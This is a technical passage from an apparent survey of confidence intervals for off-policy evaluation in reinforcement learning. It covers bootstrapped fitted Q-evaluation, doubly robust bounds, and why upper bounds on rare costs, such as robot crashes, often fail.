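$$\hat Q_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad y_i=c_i+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i')\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s_i',a),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the function class. Every round uses all $N$ recorded transitions, whichever step they come from. The estimate $\hat J$ is the average of $\hat Q_1$ over starting states and the target policy's first actions.

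If states and actions are few enough for a table, FQE and a model built from transition counts give exactly the same estimate. Suppose 2 of 100 recorded steps in a corridor end in a jam. FQE's regression for the corridor averages 100 targets, 2 of which include the cost of being jammed. The count-based model puts the chance of a jam at 2%, so it gives that cost the same weight.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, show that the equivalence extends to linear functions $\hat Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h$. The recursion becomes

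$$\hat w_h=\hat k+\hat M\hat w_{h+1},\qquad \hat J=\phi_0^\top\big(I+\hat M+\dots+\hat M^{H-1}\big)\hat k .$$

Here $\hat k$ is the least-squares prediction of the immediate cost, $\hat M$ is the least-squares prediction of the next step's features, and $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start. So linear FQE is also a model-based estimate, and its model predicts average features instead of states. This equivalence does not hold in general for neural networks, and a Q-network and a dynamics network trained on the same logs may be wrong in different places.

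### An action seen once or never

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, gave the first proof of validity. They assume that costs are bounded, that transitions are drawn independently, and that, for some fixed $\epsilon>0$, every state-action pair the target policy can visit has probability greater than $\epsilon$ under the data distribution. With $n$ transitions, the coverage of the bootstrap interval then differs from its nominal level by order $1/\sqrt n$. The result also holds for one-sided bounds, the kind needed for a budget.

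The proof is for the reflected bound, which tends to be too low when costs are rare and large. Kostrikov and Nachum note that more sophisticated bootstrap methods, such as BCa, may converge faster.

The support condition is strict. Shares add up to at most 1, so with $\epsilon=0.001$ the target policy must visit fewer than 1,000 different state-action pairs. In a finite problem, some suitable $\epsilon$ exists whenever the behaviour policy has some chance of visiting each pair that the target policy visits. Kostrikov and Nachum acknowledge that continuous problems almost never satisfy the condition.

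The bootstrap changes the dataset slightly and uses the resulting changes in the estimate to approximate the effect of real sampling noise. This works if the estimate is smooth, meaning that small changes in the data cause roughly proportional changes in the estimate. Kostrikov and Nachum show how smoothness can fail with a policy that reaches a familiar state and then takes an action that the logs may not contain. An estimator has to use some default for an unseen action, but a single record of that action replaces the default completely, so a small change in the data can cause a large change in the estimate.

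Suppose a robot's new policy turns right at a junction, a right turn always costs 1, and the estimated cost defaults to 0 for actions missing from the data. If a million records contain no right turns, adding one moves the estimated cost of the turn from 0 to 1. Adding another 100,000 right turns does not change the estimate.

Kostrikov and Nachum show with a counterexample that limiting the correction ratios is not enough to guarantee smoothness. From a starting state, the system moves to one of infinitely many rooms, reaching room $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is about 61% for the first room, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The data follow the target policy's distribution, so every correction ratio is exactly 1. But an arbitrarily small change in the data can remove a room with large enough $k$, and a single record can bring it back, so the estimate jumps however large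 the dataset is.

The counterexample shows only that the usual method of proof fails, because nobody knows in general which conditions are necessary for the bootstrap to work. But for costs, one can check that the bound itself fails. Let each room cost 1 and everything else cost 0, with a default cost of 0 and $\gamma=0.5$, so the true policy cost is 0.5. With $n$ independent transitions, the rooms missing from the data make the estimate too low by about $0.69/\sqrt n$ on average. Resampling reveals only about a quarter of this shortfall, and the random spread shrinks faster than the shortfall. At 10,000 transitions, a nominal 95% upper bound almost always falls below the true cost.

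The estimate is typically too low by less than 1% of that cost, which would rarely change a decision. The gap could matter if the rarest rooms also had the highest costs. With a default cost of 1, the estimate could not be too low.

### Smoothing towards a prior

The first of Kostrikov and Nachum's two repairs blends the records with a default, or prior. If a state and action make up a share $d$ of the records and have an average recorded cost $\bar c$, the smoothed cost is

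$$\hat c=\frac{d\,\bar c+\kappa\,c_0}{d+\kappa},$$

where $c_0$ is the prior cost and $\kappa>0$ sets the amount of smoothing. Transition probabilities get the same treatment. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $c_0=0$, one right turn in a million records now moves the estimated cost of the turn from 0 to 0.0001 instead of 1.

Kostrikov and Nachum prove that bootstrap intervals for the smoothed estimate are asymptotically correct regardless of the data's support. However, these intervals are for the *smoothed* cost, which differs from the policy's real cost. If right turns make up 2% of the logs, their smoothed cost converges to 0.67 instead of 1, and more data with the same share of right turns will not correct this error.

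A pessimistic prior makes this bias safe for an upper bound on cost. Suppose that under the prior, as in MOReL, an action costs 1 and leads to a state that costs 1 per step forever. The smoothed cost is then never below the true cost, so an asymptotically correct upper bound on the smoothed cost is also an upper bound on the true cost, even without data support.

The prior can push a policy's smoothed cost far above its true cost. Suppose the true cost is 0 and each state and action the policy visits accounts for 2% of the logs. Even with $\kappa=0.0001$, the prior adds a 0.5% chance of disaster at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the smoothed cost is about 33 out of a possible 100.

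### Adding noise to the costs

The bootstrap also tends to understate variance in small datasets. In the extreme case of a single transition, every resample is identical and the interval is a point. As a second fix, Kostrikov and Nachum include each transition three times, once as recorded, once with a constant added to the reward and once with it subtracted. They then draw resamples of the original size from the enlarged dataset. This widens the interval without moving its centre.

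A large enough constant would guarantee sufficient coverage, but for costs up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$ it would be about 122, more than the largest possible policy cost. In practice, they set it to a quarter of the standard deviation of the recorded rewards and accept somewhat loose intervals.

That rule can fail when costs are rare. If the logs contain no failures, the recorded costs have a standard deviation of zero, so the rule adds no noise and the upper bound stays at zero. Basing the constant on the largest possible cost avoids this. With 100 single-step runs of the target policy, no failures and a constant of 0.25, the noisy bootstrap gives an upper bound of about 0.034 on the failure rate, compared with the exact 95% bound of 0.030. But the noisy bound shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 runs and no failures, it is about 0.0034, more than ten times the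 exact bound of 0.0003.

### Frozen Lake and simulated robots

Kostrikov and Nachum measured coverage in Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal. The behaviour policy was the target policy with 20% random actions, which reduced the average discounted reward per step from about 0.0007 to about 0.0002. If we treat the reward as a cost, the test resembles a difficult safety problem, because the costly event is rare and the target policy causes it more than three times as often as the behaviour policy.

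The experiments used two-sided intervals, computed from 200 random datasets at each size. Bootstrap coverage was close to nominal for large datasets but far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. Adding noise corrected most of this shortfall and usually made coverage slightly too high. Most of the importance-weighted and doubly robust intervals compared had coverage that was much too low or much too high.

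Kostrikov and Nachum also tested 95% intervals on three simulated robots, Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using neural networks for both FQE and a learned dynamics model. With only 10 trajectories and no added noise, the FQE intervals often missed the true value, especially on Reacher. More noise improved coverage but sometimes widened the intervals. FQE generally did better than the dynamics model, and both did much better than bootstrapped importance weighting. In their preliminary experiments, an ensemble trained on the full dataset without resampling gave poor intervals.

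These tests used five random seeds, which is too few to measure coverage. Intervals with a true coverage of only 55% would still contain the true value in all five runs about one time in twenty.

Both methods needed regularisation. Without weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, some FQE intervals lay entirely outside the plotted range. Kostrikov and Nachum also had to clip the dynamics model's simulated states and rewards to the range in the training data, because its intervals otherwise diverged. On HalfCheetah, the regularised model's intervals missed the true value, which they attribute to bias from the regularisation.

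Weight decay and clipping both need care when applied to costs. Weight decay acts as a smooth prior determined by the network's structure. Kostrikov and Nachum rescale rewards to have a mean of zero, so a network with very small weights predicts roughly the average recorded reward at every step. With costs, the same setup would pull the estimate towards the old policy's average cost, which is unsafe if the new policy is riskier. Clipping would prevent the model from predicting any cost larger than the largest one in the logs.

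### Linear features and completeness

Hao and colleagues extend the theory from tables to linear functions, so it can apply to problems with continuous states. They prove that FQE's error approaches a normal distribution as the number of independent episodes grows, and that resampling whole episodes reproduces this distribution. The limiting variance is the lowest that any unbiased estimator can achieve.

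The variance is easiest to read for a table with separate entries for each time step. With $K$ episodes, the standard error is approximately $\sigma/\sqrt K$, where

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E\big[\rho_h^2\,\varepsilon_h^2\big],\qquad \varepsilon_h=c_h+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-Q_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The expectation is over the logs, $\rho_h$ is the correction ratio at step $h$, and $\varepsilon_h$ is how much worse that step's outcome was than expected. If the correction ratio in a loading bay is 60, noise there contributes 60 times as much variance as it would in data from the target policy.

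The linear theory needs less data support than the tabular theory. The data must vary in every direction of the feature space, but they need not contain every state the target policy visits. In the steering example, records of 10° turns are enough even for a policy that steers 50°.

This extrapolation is legitimate if the function class satisfies a condition called completeness. The class must contain the cost function and, for every function $f$ in the class, the expected value of $f$ one step later under the target policy. Tables always satisfy this condition, but linear functions often do not.

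Suppose a trolley rolls downhill and its cost at each step is its speed $v$. The regression's features are a constant and $v$, and the next speed is $v+0.1v^2$, so the current cost is linear in $v$ but the next step's cost is not. If the logs contain only speeds of 1 and 2 m/s, a straight line fits the next speeds perfectly, but at 3 m/s it predicts 3.7 when the true value is 3.9. Later rounds of the regression build on predictions that are already too low.

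Even when the function class contains the true Q-function, accurate evaluation without completeness can require exponentially many samples, unless the correction ratios are uniformly bounded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite a 2020 proof of this in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*. They add that when completeness fails, the theory can still describe the statistical error, but the approximation error needs a separate analysis. The bootstrap bound does not include the approximation error.

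### Whole episodes or single transitions

Kostrikov and Nachum resample single transitions, which matches their assumption that transitions are independent. Real logs consist of episodes, and the steps within an episode depend on each other. Hao and colleagues argue that resampling transitions can therefore produce the wrong error distribution, and they compared both methods with the true distribution in two small environments. The widths of the resulting intervals were:

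| Environment | True distribution | Whole episodes | Single transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Taxi | 1.33 | 1.28 | 2.08 |

Resampling transitions made the intervals 34% and 56% too wide, which is inefficient but conservative. The variance printed for the true distribution in Cliff Walking, 0.45, is probably a misprint for 0.045, since a normal distribution with a 90% interval of width 0.70 has a variance of about 0.045. The printed value would wrongly suggest that resampling transitions, with a variance of 0.082, made the intervals too narrow.

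Resampling transitions seems to give the right variance in the limit if the state is complete and the function class is right, although Hao and colleagues conclude that it is inconsistent, meaning that it stays wrong however much data there is. Under those conditions, each $\varepsilon_h$ in their variance formula averages zero given everything earlier in the episode. Errors from different steps are then uncorrelated, so resampling them separately gives the same limiting variance as resampling whole episodes. Wang and colleagues later found that intervals from the two methods often differed greatly in small samples but nearly matched by 500 to 1,000 episodes, which fits this explanation.

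Resampling whole episodes is still safer because it does not rely on these assumptions. Suppose the logs omit a robot's motor temperature, and an overheated motor raises the cost of all 100 steps in an episode by the same amount. Resampling steps separately treats this as 100 independent errors, which makes the estimated standard error from this source ten times too small. Resampling episodes avoids this problem, but it does not remove any bias from the missing temperature.

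Resampling episodes requires many episodes. If the logs consist of one long trajectory, every resample is the original dataset. Su and colleagues prove that regenerating the data from an estimated model works for a single trajectory if the problem is finite, every state and action keeps recurring in the logs, and the influence of early events fades quickly enough. The behaviour policy may depend on the whole history, as a human operator's decisions might. Simulating it from the frequency of each action in each state is still enough, because the limiting distribution depends only on how often each state and action occurs in the data.

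In Su and colleagues' RiverSwim tests, these intervals had better coverage than the episode bootstrap, which was poorly calibrated with little data and short episodes. The percentile version did better than the reflected one. The tests used only behaviour policies that ignore history, so only the proof supports the method for policies that depend on it.

### A shortcut for large datasets

Refitting FQE hundreds of times is slow when there are many episodes. To speed it up, Hao and colleagues draw a new random subset of $s$ episodes without replacement each time, resample $K$ episodes from it, and record the difference between the estimates from the resample and the subset. The resample has the full size $K$, so the differences have the right scale, but it contains at most $s$ distinct episodes, so it takes less time to process. With $s=\sqrt K$, each refit for a dataset of 10,000 episodes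 uses at most 100 distinct ones. The method performed competitively in Cliff Walking, and they recommend subsets somewhat larger than $\sqrt K$.

The shortcut can fail when costs are rare. If 5 of the 10,000 episodes contain a failure, about 95% of subsets contain none. In those subsets, both estimates are zero, so their difference is too. Fewer than 5% of the recorded differences can therefore be negative, and the reflected 95% upper bound equals the original estimate. The ordinary bootstrap would include a failure in more than 99% of resamples.

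### How many episodes are enough?

Hao and colleagues tested 90% bootstrap intervals on a version of Cliff Walking with random moves and a penalty of 50 for a fall. Coverage was too low with 10 episodes but approached 90% as the number of episodes grew. The intervals were nearly as narrow as ones computed from the true error distribution, and much narrower than a guaranteed importance-weighted interval. Hao and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for datasets of more than 50 episodes.

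The bootstrap also had good coverage in Mountain Car, with a random force on the car and 400 radial basis functions as features. The bootstrap intervals were much tighter than the only guaranteed interval then available for FQE with function approximation.

The threshold in Frozen Lake also seemed to be about 50 episodes, but it probably won't be the same for other problems. In a closely related cliff task, Wang and colleagues still got intervals too wide to be useful with that many episodes. For safety costs, the number of episodes that contain a failure matters more than the total number, because the bound is zero if no episode contains a failure.

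The last experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which a policy chooses among antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 when the patient is discharged and −1 when the patient reaches a life-critical state. Hao and colleagues fitted the Q-function with a neural network and plotted joint confidence regions for two policies, using 100, 300 and 500 episodes. They judge the regions effective but report no coverage rate, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often a neural-network bound would fail.

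### What remains unproved for neural networks

Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to smooth nonlinear functions $f_\theta$ with a fixed number of parameters $\theta$. Each regression sets the gradient of the squared error to zero, so FQE solves a system of equations for the parameters. Because $f_\theta$ is smooth, it is almost linear in $\theta$ close to the true solution. FQE therefore behaves like the linear version with $\nabla_\theta f$ as its feature vector, and the bootstrap is again asymptotically valid.

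The proof also covers a version that gives each episode a random positive weight instead of drawing episodes with replacement. Every episode stays in the data, so estimates don't jump to a default. But if a table contains only one record of an action, changing that record's weight does not change the action's estimated cost, so the spread of the estimates reflects none of the uncertainty about that cost.

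The assumptions include completeness, functions that are three times continuously differentiable, and parameters confined to a bounded region. The equations must also have a unique solution and be nondegenerate there, meaning that any small change in the parameters affects the equations. Neural networks generally violate the uniqueness condition because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the function. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the parameters can move without changing any prediction on the data.

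The published argument does not apply directly here, but the bootstrap may still be valid, since a policy's cost depends on the function and not on which set of parameters represents it. Many networks also use rectified linear units, which are not differentiable at zero. Zhang and colleagues expect that extending the argument to such networks will be fairly easy, but leave it for future work.

Training practice also departs from the theory, which assumes that each regression reaches its minimum almost exactly and that any regularisation fades quickly as data accumulate. Kostrikov and Nachum instead ran a million gradient steps towards slowly moving targets, with a fixed weight decay. A network may stop far from the minimum, and it may stop in a similar place on every resample, in which case the bootstrap spread would not include the error. Different random starting weights can also add spread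 unrelated to sampling noise. An interval can therefore be too narrow or too wide.

The 2026 proofs by Wang and colleagues and by Su and colleagues widen the range of usable datasets, but both cover only finite sets of states and actions. Su and colleagues name function approximation as future work.

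## How are intervals built around doubly robust estimates, and when do they fail?

A fitted Q-function of the wrong form gives a biased cost estimate, and refitting it to resampled data does not reveal the bias. A doubly robust estimate corrects the Q-function using the observed costs. This estimate is an average over records, so an upper bound can be computed directly from its standard error. The bound can work well when the logs contain many costly events, but when such events are rare, the bound may be zero in most datasets.

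### The estimate

Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of long-run cost, from FQE or a learned model, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its average over the target policy's actions in state $s$. The prediction error at a recorded step is

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t),$$

which is positive if the step turned out worse than $\hat Q$ predicted. Jiang and Li define their estimate recursively, from the last step to the first. Written as a sum over $H$ steps, with $\hat V$ set to zero after the last one, the score of a trajectory is

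$$X=\hat V(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\lambda_t\,\delta_t .$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ is the target policy's probability of the recorded actions up to step $t$, divided by the behaviour policy's. The estimated policy cost $\hat J$ is the average score. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, $\hat J$ is the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. A perfect $\hat Q$ removes the variance from the behaviour policy's random choice of actions, but the variance from random costs and transitions remains, multiplied by the squared weights.

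A second version replaces the long product with an estimated correction ratio $\hat w(s,a)$:

$$\hat J=\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\underset{\text{transitions}}{\text{average}}\;\hat w(s,a)\,\delta .$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns an average per step into a discounted total.

The two versions differ greatly in variance. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derive the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. This minimum generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it grows at most with the square of that number if the current state is assumed to contain everything relevant about the past and the correction ratios are bounded. A companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019),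 covers runs of unlimited length. In such runs, product weights must grow more slowly than $\gamma^{-t}$, which is about 1% per step at $\gamma=0.99$. Correction ratios avoid this limit, and even a single long trajectory can be enough.

Product weights are still useful when the logs omit part of the state, because they depend only on the probability each policy gives to each logged action. Correction ratios based on the recorded state may be wrong in that case, for example when a robot's records lack its motor temperature.

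### Two errors that multiply

The one-step identity for learned models also applies to a fitted $\hat Q$. If the correction ratios are right, the weighted prediction errors average out to exactly the amount by which $\hat Q$ misstates the policy cost. If $w$ is the true ratio and $\bar\delta(s,a)$ is the average prediction error at a state and action, the bias of the estimate is therefore

$$\mathbb E[\hat J]-J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat w-w)\,\bar\delta\,\big],$$

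where the expectation on the right is over the logged states and actions. The bias is zero if the ratios are right, and also if $\hat Q$ is right, because $\bar\delta$ is then zero everywhere.

In the warehouse, the loading bay accounts for 2% of the logs and 6% of the target policy's time, so its correction ratio is 3. Suppose the average prediction error in the bay is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$. On its own, $\hat Q$ understates the policy cost by $100\times0.06\times0.5=3$. The doubly robust estimate removes this bias entirely if the ratio is correct. If the ratio is estimated as 2, the correction adds back only 2, and the estimate is still too low by 1. If the errors in the ratio and the prediction were both half as large, the remaining bias would be 0.25.

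The estimate is too low when $\hat w$ is too small in the places where $\hat Q$ understates the cost. Thin data can easily produce both errors together, because a regularised learner with few records of the bay may pull the ratio towards 1 and the predicted cost towards that of the rest of the warehouse.

The bias formula assumes that the analyst did not fit $\hat Q$ and $\hat w$ to the records being averaged. A large network may memorise the recorded costs, in which case its prediction errors on those records, and hence the correction, are close to zero. Cross-fitting avoids this problem:

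1. Split the trajectories at random into $K$ groups, with $K$ at least 2.
2. For each group, fit $\hat Q$ and $\hat w$ using only the other groups.
3. Score the trajectories in the group with these fits.
4. Average the scores over all groups.

Jiang and Li used this method to avoid wasting data, and Kallus and Uehara later analysed it. Without data splitting, Kallus and Uehara's proofs require a limit on the complexity of the fitted functions, which many machine-learning methods do not satisfy. They suggest averaging over several random splits to reduce the noise from any single split.

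### The usual upper bound

Scores from separate trajectories are nearly independent, so with enough trajectories their average is approximately normal. If $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $n$ scores, the upper bound at level 95% is

$$U=\hat J+1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

According to Jiang and Li, practitioners use this approximation because bounds with a strict guarantee are usually too pessimistic.

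With correction ratios, one can instead use the standard deviation of the scores of single transitions. In large samples, their variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E\big[w^2\,(c+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are the true functions. This is also the lowest variance that Kallus and Uehara find to be possible. The formula contains no term for the errors in $\hat Q$ and $\hat w$, so the analyst can compute the standard error as if both were known.

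This shortcut is valid only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. If the error in $\hat w$ shrinks as $n^{-a}$ and the error in $\hat Q$ as $n^{-b}$, their product shrinks as $n^{-(a+b)}$, so $a+b$ must exceed one half. A common way to meet this condition is for both errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

Suppose the estimate is too low by half a standard error. A nominal 95% upper bound then has 87% coverage. If the errors of both nuisance models shrink as $n^{-1/4}$, coverage stays at 87% as the sample grows. If both shrink as $n^{-1/6}$, coverage falls to 74% with 64 times as much data.

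The interval therefore has stricter requirements than the estimate. The estimate converges to the true cost if either $\hat Q$ or $\hat w$ is right in the limit. But if $\hat Q$ stays wrong, the bias shrinks only as fast as the error in $\hat w$, which for flexible methods is usually slower than $n^{-1/2}$. The interval's coverage then deteriorates even though the estimate converges.

A known behaviour policy removes this difficulty for product weights, because exact weights make the estimate unbiased for any $\hat Q$ fitted on separate data. The usual variance formula still requires $\hat Q$ to converge to the truth, but the speed of convergence doesn't matter. Recording the probability of each action during data collection is therefore valuable.

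Jiang and Li tested such bounds in Mountain Car. They chose among candidate policies by estimated reward minus a multiple of the standard error, and kept the old policy if no candidate looked better. To test safety, they trained the candidates to perform badly. Smaller multiples led to worse choices. With 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance weighting at the same multiple. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen policies, not interval coverage.

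### Removing more of the bias

The product of the errors in $\hat Q$ and $\hat w$ may still be too large, for example when both come from neural networks trained on many state variables. *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same correction a second time. The method first corrects $\hat Q$ at every state and action, then inserts the corrected version into the doubly robust formula.

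The first step requires a conditional correction ratio, which compares how often the target policy visits one state-action pair after starting from another with how often that pair appears in the dataset. The bias is now a product of three errors. In the loading-bay example, the estimated ratio was two thirds of the true one, which reduced the understatement from 3 to 1. If every conditional ratio is also two thirds of its true value, the second correction reduces the understatement to 1/3, and each further correction divides it by 3.

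One extra round is enough if all three errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions. With enough rounds, any polynomial rate is sufficient. For instance, if every error shrinks as $n^{-1/10}$, the method needs four extra rounds. Computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and more rounds also increase the variance in small samples.

Shi and colleagues call their estimate triply robust because it converges if any one of the three ingredients is correct. The conditional and ordinary ratios are not fully independent, though, because averaging a correct conditional ratio over the starting states and actions gives a correct ordinary ratio. Shi and colleagues also expect the conditional ratio to be harder to learn, and they did not check how well they had learned it.

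Their first test used three states arranged in a circle, and they added errors of a chosen size to the true $Q$ and $w$. The standard doubly robust interval's coverage was about the nominal 90% when the errors shrank as $n^{-1/2}$, but lower when they shrank more slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$ or $n^{-1/6}$. The debiased interval reached its nominal coverage in all three cases.

They then compared five kinds of interval in two simulators. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole for 300 steps, and in Diabetes, a policy manages a patient's health over 200 steps. Most settings had only 20 trajectories, and each coverage figure came from 200 repetitions.

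| Interval | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Nominal in all settings | Slightly wider than doubly robust |
| Doubly robust | Too low | Narrow |
| CoinDICE (empirical likelihood) | Far too low in all settings | Narrowest |
| Importance weighting, bootstrap | Too low | Very wide |
| Importance weighting, guaranteed bound | No shortfall reported | Very wide |

The debiased interval was only slightly wider than the doubly robust one, so the doubly robust interval probably failed mainly because of bias. Shi and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's failure to dependence between successive steps, but extreme weights in a sample of 20 trajectories could also have caused it. The coverage figures are again for two-sided intervals.

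### Normal, Student's *t* or bootstrap?

The normal bound treats $\hat\sigma$ as exact, although the analyst estimates it from the same data. Student's *t* distribution allows for this by using a larger multiple. For a diabetes dataset of six patients that Shi and colleagues mention, the multiple rises from 1.645 to 2.015 if each patient supplies one score, which makes the margin 22% wider. With 50 trajectories, the margin is only 2% wider. The *t* multiple is exact for normally distributed scores but does not correct for skewness or bias. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) suggest it as an option for small samples but do not test it.

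One comparison of normal and bootstrap intervals for importance-weighted estimates used three simulators and hospital records. The bootstrap intervals ranged from 8% narrower to 3% wider than the normal ones, and both kinds contained the true value in the runs shown. Switching from a normal interval to a simple bootstrap may therefore not change much when weighted scores are the problem.

A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow because the bootstrap holds the fitted models fixed. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) checks 12,960 nominal 95% percentile intervals for one-step decisions, built by resampling each unit's contribution without refitting the models. Intervals for estimates that relied only on an outcome model had 89% coverage, because they omitted the variation from fitting that model. For a cross-fitted doubly robust estimate, this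 variation becomes negligible in large samples if both models converge quickly enough, but it may matter in small ones. The weighted doubly robust bootstrap of Hanna and colleagues also reuses one model, and Wang and colleagues note that it came without a proof of consistency.

### When the value model or the weights are wrong

A doubly robust interval can still have good coverage when one of its two models is wrong, if the other converges quickly. *Estimating causal effects of functional treatments with modified functional treatment policies* (2026) tests bootstrap intervals for one-step treatments with 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes, from 100 to 1,600. Coverage was good if either the weighting model or the outcome model was correct, and poor if neither was. With one correct model, the estimate's error shrank at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but it might shrink more slowly if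 that model were a slowly converging network.

A bad value model can also make an interval extremely wide. Mandyam and colleagues fitted $\hat Q$ by deep Q-learning for a standard doubly robust estimate. The interval was $5.5\times10^{31}$ wide on HalfCheetah, where the true value was about 1,976, and $7.6\times10^{21}$ wide on the hospital records, where the true value was 0.746. Intervals this wide contain the true value but are useless. They attribute the widths to inaccurate Q-functions. The problem was less obvious in an inventory simulator, where the doubly robust interval was 42% wider than one from importance weighting without a value model.

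The paper's own method, DR-PPI, replaces $\hat Q$ with simulated trajectories. It adds the average simulated return to the average weighted return from the logs, then subtracts the returns of simulations that start in the same states as the logged runs. Its nominal 95% intervals had 96% to 98% coverage, but each figure comes from only 25 or 50 repetitions.

A perfect simulator cannot correct wrong weights in DR-PPI, because the two simulated averages cancel in expectation. DR-PPI is therefore not doubly robust in the sense of the product formula. In the inventory task, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. Mandyam and colleagues raised five of the assumed probabilities by a fixed amount and lowered five others by the same amount. Coverage fell from 96% with no error to 90% when that amount was 0.01 and 82% when it was 0.02.

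### A few very large weights

Even exact ratios can make the normal approximation fail. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue in which the new policy increases the rate of arrivals. Suppose a single server is busy half the time under the old policy. In the standard model of such a queue, the probability of finding $s$ customers is $0.5\times0.5^s$. If the server is busy 75% of the time under the new policy, this probability is $0.25\times0.75^s$, so the correction ratio is

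$$w(s)=0.5\times1.5^s .$$

The ratio is 29 for a queue of 10 and 1,663 for a queue of 20. Long queues are so rare in the logs that the average ratio is still 1, but the average squared ratio is infinite. If outcomes at long queues are at all noisy, the estimate's variance is infinite too. Any real dataset still gives a finite standard error, which reflects only the queue lengths that happened to occur.

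A smaller change in policy would not cause this problem. If the server were busy 60% of the time under the new policy, the average squared ratio would be 1.14. The problem would begin at about 71% busy time.

Mehrabi and Wager truncate the ratios at a chosen limit. If the average squared ratio is finite, then with a suitable limit the estimate is still approximately normal and converges at the usual rate. If it is infinite, the truncated estimate still converges, but more slowly, and the usual normal interval is no longer justified.

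When weights are heavy-tailed, a typical interval can be misleadingly narrow. In a simulation of one-step treatments, *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) finds that the average width of doubly robust intervals increased with sample size while the median width decreased. Larger datasets were more likely to include an extreme observation, which made a few intervals very wide.

The standard error depends on the same few large weights as the estimate. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) measures the consequences in simulated datasets of 91 banks, about 20 of which received a treatment. Over 400 repetitions, nominal 95% doubly robust intervals covered the true effect 95.5% of the time when treated and untreated banks were similar, but 89.5% when they were less similar. Coverage was still only 88.75% with the true value and weighting functions.

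Effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision, explains much of this result. It is usually calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, and for the untreated banks it fell from 48 to about 9. With so few effective records, the estimated variance also tended to be too small.

### Rare harms and the asymmetry between cost and reward

A warehouse robot can take a short cut between shelves. Suppose 5% of short cuts end in a crash that costs 1, and nothing else has a cost. The old policy takes the short cut on 2% of runs, so one run in 1,000 ends in a crash. The new policy always takes it, so its true cost is 0.05, five times a budget of 0.01. Each recorded run that takes the short cut has weight $1/0.02=50$, and every other run has weight zero.

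With 500 recorded runs and $\hat Q=0$, the possible results are as follows:

| Crashes in the data | Share of datasets | Estimate | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0.30 or more | 0.17 or more | 0.58 or more |

The estimate is unbiased, since its average over all datasets is 0.05. But the nominal 95% bound fails in 61% of datasets, and each failure is a false certification. If no run has a cost, a Q-function fitted to the data will normally be zero as well, so the doubly robust correction is zero too. Student's *t* and the bootstrap also give an upper bound of zero.

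The failure rate falls slowly with more data. With 3,000 runs, only 5% of datasets contain no crash, but the bound still fails in about 20% of all datasets because a single crash does not raise the bound to 0.05. With 10,000 runs, it fails in about 7%.

If a crash were instead a reward of 1, the same scores would give a very safe lower bound. The bound $\hat J-1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ exceeds the true value only if the data contain at least four crashes, which happens in about 0.2% of datasets. The upper bound fails in 61% of datasets, although both bounds have a nominal failure rate of 5%.

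The asymmetry comes from skewness, which makes both the estimate and its standard error too low in most datasets. When the estimate is too high, the standard error is also large, which protects a lower bound on reward. An upper bound on cost is less reliable because its margin is smallest when the estimate is too low.

Clipping large weights makes this worse. Mandyam and colleagues clip them at a level proportional to $\sqrt n$, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. In the short-cut example, clipping at exactly $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ would reduce the average estimate from 0.05 to 0.022.

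In a doubly robust estimate, the direction of this bias depends on $\hat Q$, because the weights multiply prediction errors rather than costs. Clipping removes part of the correction for those errors. The estimate is therefore biased downward if $\hat Q$ is too low where the weights are large, and upward, which is the safe direction, if $\hat Q$ is too high there.

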